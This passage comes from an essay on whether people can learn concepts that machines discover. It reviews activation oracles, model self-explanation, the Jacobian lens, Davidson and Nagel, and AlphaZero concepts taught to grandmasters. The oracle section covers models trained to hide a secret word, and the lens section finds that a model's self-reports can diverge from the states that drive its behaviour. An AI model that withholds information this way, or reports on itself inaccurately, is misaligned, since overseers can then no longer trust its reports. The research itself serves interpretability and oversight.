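The researchers tested the oracles on things that had not appeared in the recorded text. In one test, they used 20 versions of a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to drop hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle the activity from a sentence that contained only a name. When asked for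 details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three publicly available models answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time.

When the researchers asked the publicly available models about these people directly, the models got over 80 per cent right. So an oracle is a poor substitute for direct questions when the model will answer them, and is more useful when the model has been trained to withhold information.

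The test with names was meant to rule out a shortcut. An oracle might reconstruct the text around a recording and then answer as any reader of that text would, using nothing else in the activity. It would resemble the reporter that works out what people would believe about the diamond. A name alone doesn't reveal anyone's favourite food, so this shortcut can't account for all the correct answers about food. But for most questions the text contains clues, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists the shortcut as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

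Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles often gave wrong answers, and answered even when they had little evidence, because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty. This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for an unfamiliar concept. Like the method that translated agents' messages into the nearest English word, an oracle may give the nearest familiar description, but it gives no distance to show how poor the match is.

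### Does a model explain itself best?

If a model has some special access to its own workings, it should be easier to train it to explain itself than to explain another model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave each explainer the direction of one unit from a sparse autoencoder and trained it to describe what kind of text activates that unit. They then compared its descriptions of 1,550 other units with existing labels, using a second model to score the match from 0 to 100.

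| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor), trained | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with its number format matched first | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B (from another company), trained | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, without matching | 63.9 |
| Label of the most similar training unit | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 |

Without training, the model was bad at describing its own units, so its answers would have told the researchers little. Training helped a great deal, and it helped Llama 3.1 more than the model from another company did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3.1's predecessor did just as well, and the larger model gained ten points when the researchers first matched its number format to the smaller model's. The advantage seems to come more from similarity between the models than from self-knowledge.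 Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

Each known answer in this test was an ordinary English description that an automatic procedure had matched to a unit's activity, which is not quite a fact about the model. If English had no word for what a unit tracked, its label would be vague or wrong, and a good explainer would learn to give vague or wrong labels too.

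Two of their other tasks don't have this weakness. In one, they took a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from the same prompt about Rome, and recorded the output. The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. In the other, it had to predict what would happen to an answer if they deleted part of the question, such as a hint. An experiment determines the right answer in both tasks, so nobody has to label a state. Li and colleagues report that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than other models in these tasks too. Such an explainer could predict that the meat robot would keep a certain chop if its maker switched D off. She could rely on that prediction even if neither she nor the explainer had a word for D.

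### States that a model can't report

All these methods assume that the relevant state can influence what the model writes about itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that can. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured how a small change in internal activity at one point in a text would alter the activity in the final layer, at that point and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

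J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens multiplies the model's current activity by J and converts the result into scores for tokens. This gives a list of words that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

The researchers tested the lens by changing what it showed. In one example, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model wrote "Rugby". They then split the model's overall representation of each of various concepts into a part that the lens could express in a few words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Yet swapping that part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers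 in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

The remainder still affects what the model writes. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines at roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens the difference to that between adjusting your posture and deliberately planning a trip to the shops.

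So a model can answer correctly about a quantity it uses while drawing the answer from a different state than the one that guides its behaviour. If training changed the state behind the line breaks, the model's answer might stay the same. This also makes a model's failure to mention something weak evidence that nothing is there. If D belonged to the part that doesn't reach the lens, the model might write that it had noticed nothing about the meat while D kept moving the arm.

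This remainder held over 90 per cent of the model's representation of an ordinary concept, so it isn't simply a store of concepts that people can't understand. The lens, in its basic form, can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. A concept with no such token might appear as a mixture of several words or not at all, even if the model was using it in its reasoning. A state that the model can't report may also be easy for a person to describe. For example, anyone could count the characters to find out what the model was tracking when it broke its lines.

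## Can people learn a concept that a machine found first?

Someone who counts the characters in a line already knows what a number is. Learning a concept that nobody has had before is harder, especially from a machine that can't explain it. Before asking how people could learn such a concept, we should ask whether some concepts might be impossible for people to learn, however good the teaching. Some philosophers have denied that the idea of an unlearnable concept makes sense.

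### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, took two groups to have different conceptual schemes, or systems of concepts, only if nobody can translate their languages into each other. He then asked what grounds we could have for calling something a language if we could translate none of it.

One quick answer is that anything showing we can't interpret an activity also shows that it isn't speech. Davidson thought this was true but that it needed an argument. He pointed out that asserting something requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly say what a speaker's are unless we can translate her words. An intermediary wouldn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian says he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would have only our own translation of his claim to go on, and we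 would start to wonder whether it was correct.

Perhaps a language is anything that fits experience, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson replied that for sentences to fit all the possible evidence is simply for them to be true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and he doubted that we understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence *s*, a statement of the form

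*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. For a language we can't translate, we have nothing to put in place of *p*.

Davidson also considered languages we can only partly translate. If a friend with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a yawl, she probably uses "yawl" differently from us. But we could instead say that she has a false belief about the boat, and, as in radical interpretation generally, no evidence can force us to choose between these explanations. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours.

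Davidson's argument is a problem only for the idea of a machine that speaks a language we don't understand at all. He allowed that one language may have simple words that match nothing in another, and thought we can make sense of such gaps when most of the rest can be translated. D could be a gap of this kind. The maker of the meat robot understands its arm, its score and nearly everything it does with meat, but has no word for one of its states. The robot also doesn't speak a language, and on Dretske's theory D has a content without one.

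It is also unclear whether we may add words to the language we translate into. If we may not, a small child's language is a counterexample, since nobody can translate "mortgage" into it. Hernández Iglesias objects on similar grounds in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that Davidson's principle is incompatible with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. If we may add words, the maker can introduce "the D smell" and translate D perfectly, but she will understand D no better than before.

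### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel defended the idea that some things may be beyond what we could ever conceive. He meant things that people could grasp only if their minds improved dramatically, not things they just haven't learned about yet. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) explains the difference with the example of someone who has never seen snow, who may be unable to think about snow falling but can learn to.

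Nagel compared us with people whose mental age stays at nine. They can't understand some truths because they can't acquire the concepts, and there could be beings who understand truths that are beyond us for the same reason. We can still say that such truths may exist, because we have general ideas like "exists" and "true", even if we lack the more specific concepts that apply.

Edward objected that Nagel explains why this picture is natural but doesn't answer Davidson's reason for rejecting it, which came from Tarski. Edward also thought Nagel had overlooked another way something could be beyond us. In his example, a child who can play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players show her on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. She can't follow the explanation, even though she has every concept in it, such as "king" and "move". So superior beings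 might state truths that we could translate into our language and still not understand. Davidson could accept this, because he denied only that there are truths our language can't express.

Nagel's comparison makes it reasonable to think that a machine could have a concept that no person can learn, but it doesn't show that any machine has one. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books compares our possible limits in physics to a dog's inability to understand calculus. People have an advantage over dogs here because we can add words to our language, draw diagrams and teach one another.

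Edward's chess example is more useful to a programmer. If people fail to learn from a machine, they may lack a concept, or they may have all the concepts but be unable to keep track of how they combine. A new word might help people who lack the concept by giving them something to practise with, but those who can't keep track would need a shorter explanation or a better memory.

### How to find a concept in AlphaZero

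DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. A grandmaster who studies the program therefore starts with the kind of common ground that Davidson thought necessary.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that it corresponds to a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. They had no list of concepts to look for, so they relied on the search AlphaZero uses to choose a move, which explores possible continuations and rates one line of play above the others.

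At each step *t* of a line, the network's activity in a given layer is a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺ comes from the best line and z⁻ from a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with (5, 2, 1) for the best line and (3, 2, 4) for the worse one. Then *v* = (1, 0, 0) passes, because 5 is greater than 3. Leaving aside a list of zeros, which would pass trivially, many choices of *v* may pass, and the method looks for one whose entries have a small total size. This leaves most of them at zero. To narrow the choice further, Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branch off from the best one at later moves. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

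The researchers also looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late. They compared two versions of the program that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and kept only the positions where the two versions chose different moves as best.

Many of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they collected positions, which they called prototypes, in which the inequality held for the concept's *v*. They chose an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it to imitate the finished version on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes taught it as much about such positions as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The teachability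 test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

To measure novelty, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They took the main directions in which the activity varied within each set, and tried to rebuild *v* by combining the first *k* directions from one set or the other:

novelty = (error with human games) − (error with AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 concepts in 100 passed both filters.

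The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with games grandmasters have played, so it does not account for plans they considered but rejected, perhaps as too slow. Schut and colleagues recognised that a new concept may be closely related to old ones, and they chose this measure partly because judgements of novelty are subjective.

### Four world champions take lessons

The researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve puzzles from three or four of the concepts, four per concept. The players then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. The researchers chose at random which puzzles came first. They did not name or describe the concepts, or tell the players which concept each puzzle used. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

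| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right if both totals were 16.)

In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

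In another puzzle, drawn from a concept that one of the grandmasters studied, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as general principles recommend. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn advances to h6 to attack it. The bishop reaches the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and continues developing its pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost otherwise.

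### A concept, or just better moves?

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small given their own counts. If scores rose by at least one puzzle on eight concepts, fell by at least one on two, and rose by 11 in total, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that. A cruder calculation is less encouraging. If gains and losses had been equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would have risen about 5 per cent of the time by chance. With only four players, the experiment can't be much more than the proof of concept that Schut and colleagues call it.

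There was also no control group. None of the players studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, so we don't know how much they would have gained from any lesson with the program. The researchers had made this comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero. Training on prototypes of a concept improved its play even in positions chosen at random, and did so more than training on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes may simply be very instructive chess positions.

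Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players at this level, who look for such moves all the time. But these players had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before the lessons, so a general hint could still have helped them a lot. Since each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have tested the players on each other's puzzles. If players improved just as much on concepts they had not studied, that would suggest they had learned something more general.

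Another gap in the test was that every puzzle called for one of the concepts, so someone who had learned only to distrust the obvious move would have done well. To find out whether players can tell when a concept applies, researchers would need to add similar-looking positions in which the natural move is best. In the bishop puzzle, they could start with the black pawn already on h6, so that there would be nothing to provoke. The kitchen hand learning to recognise the D smell also needs to be tested on samples that don't set D off, because otherwise he can score full marks by saying yes every time.

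The players' comments show that they often understood individual plans. One player explained, in familiar chess terms only, that a quiet queen move stopped a black knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance on the other side of the board, and called this "not natural". It is much less clear whether anyone understood what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element is not obvious. They suggest that the concept behind the bishop and queen puzzles uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but that describes much of good chess. Their graph of how the concept relates to human ones links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

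Edward's example gives another reason for caution. A world champion who misses a queen sacrifice may lack the idea, or may have it but not calculate far enough to see that it works. A puzzle score doesn't distinguish between the two. Schut and colleagues say they are interested in new knowledge and new ways of reasoning, not raw computing power, but the puzzle solutions came from a program that searches ahead.

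### What happened to Go

Professional Go players are a far larger group and have had much longer to learn from machines. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game astonished commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. Since a similar program became publicly available in 2017, people have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often.

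The players' decisions also improved. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that decision quality was fairly stable until early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues used Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software as a rough control group. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers who had the software did. Military service may affect a player's game in other ways, but the comparison makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a general trend.

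In 2023, Shin and colleagues examined whether players had also become more original. *Computers and chess masters* reports that they found greater novelty was associated with better decisions after the programs appeared, which suggests that players were finding good strategies nobody had tried. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), Shin and colleagues argue that people have not just blindly copied the programs' innovations, and that the programs have improved human reasoning.

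Beheim's own study found a smaller effect on openings. He examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, measuring how varied the first moves were and how quickly fashions changed. The programs caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. The two results are compatible, because openings are a small part of the game and players can handle the same opening better than before. Still, such a limited change in human play does not look like players adopting a wholly foreign way of thinking.

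Beheim also describes how players can take up a better move, or drop a worse one, without knowing why. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called a particular eighth move poor. It had been popular for years and had a respectable record, but it soon disappeared from professional play. Some players may have worked out what was wrong with it, and others may have taken his word. A superhuman program has even more authority, so the same could happen whenever it gives a move a low rating. If players then dropped the move, that would show only that they trust the program.

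The Go evidence covers many more players than the chess evidence and includes people without access to the programs. But it is weaker in one way, because nobody isolated a concept in a Go program and then checked whether people had learned it.

### Referring, using and understanding

The maker of the smell network can refer to what D detects by deferring to the machine, much as Putnam deferred to people who can recognise elms. But she has to decide whether "the D smell" means whatever sets D off, including a fresh chop that smells of kitchen soap, or only what D has the function of detecting. Putnam could ask botanists, who might correct one another. When there is only one machine to defer to, someone must study its training to find out what D's function is, if it has one.

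Once Schut and colleagues had a vector for a concept, they could have named it, and readers of their paper could have used the name to talk about the concept without being able to apply it. The grandmasters, by contrast, began to find the right moves more often but had no name for what they had learned, and may not have realised that certain puzzles belonged together. A person can therefore make progress towards using a concept correctly before having a word for it. A word could help after that, because players who have one can compare cases and argue about whether a position is an example of the concept. This is one reason for giving machine concepts new names.

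Correct use comes in degrees. The grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero on 47 per cent of the new puzzles, which is useful progress but some way from mastery. An early version of AlphaZero can also learn to use the concepts, but like the kitchen hand it has no standard of its own, and few people would say that correct use alone shows it understands them.

A grandmaster would show more understanding if she could correctly predict which small change to a position would make the plan fail, because she would then have grasped something about why it works. She might even find a position where AlphaZero follows the plan and shouldn't. The pawn on h6 is the kind of detail she could point to, but it explains only one position. Someone who understands the concept should be able to make such predictions for new positions that share the idea but look quite different.

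### Do we need a definition?

The maker may understand D before anyone can define it in words she already knows. A definition such as "fat in the early stages of spoiling" would still be valuable, because it would connect the smell with facts she could not learn by sniffing.

But definitions can't always be necessary, because a child learning her first words has no other words to define them with. She hears people use "dog" for various dogs, tries it on a sheep, and someone corrects her. Later she can wonder whether a wolf is a kind of dog, and notice when an adult makes a mistake. Most adults couldn't define "dog" well either, but we don't usually conclude that they fail to understand it.

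Children can often learn a concept from a few examples because they see and hear much as their parents do and tend to group things in similar ways. People learning from a machine may lack this advantage. A pupil whose tendencies differ from the teacher's may settle on a different concept that fits the same examples. The grandmasters share the rules of chess and many concepts with AlphaZero, but not its tendency to treat the queen as expendable. They may need more examples than a child does, especially ones that show their first guess is wrong. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would be closer to how a child learns than studying a fixed set of solutions.

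People can also learn a skill through practice before anyone describes it to them. Experts who sort newly hatched chicks by sex were long a favourite example of people who learn a skill over years of practice and can't put it into words. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked beginners to sort 18 photographs of chicks, and they did only slightly better than chance. The beginners were then told where to look and how to tell the sexes apart by whether the shape there was a bulge or was flat or hollow. With the same photographs, they now did about as well as a group of experts. The skill could therefore be described briefly, although most people who learned it through practice had never needed the description.

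The kitchen hand might be in the same position as the chick sorters. Once he can recognise the D smell with the machine switched off, he can take it to people with other expertise. A chemist could ask him which samples smell strongest, or give him samples that differ in only one substance, and together they might identify the smell as "early spoiling". Even if they never do, he could still come to understand the smell the way most of us understand "dog". Besides knowing which samples set D off, he would need to expect certain things of meat that has the smell, and usually be right. He should also be able to sniff the soapy chop, judge that D is wrong about it, and be proved right when the chop is still good a week later.
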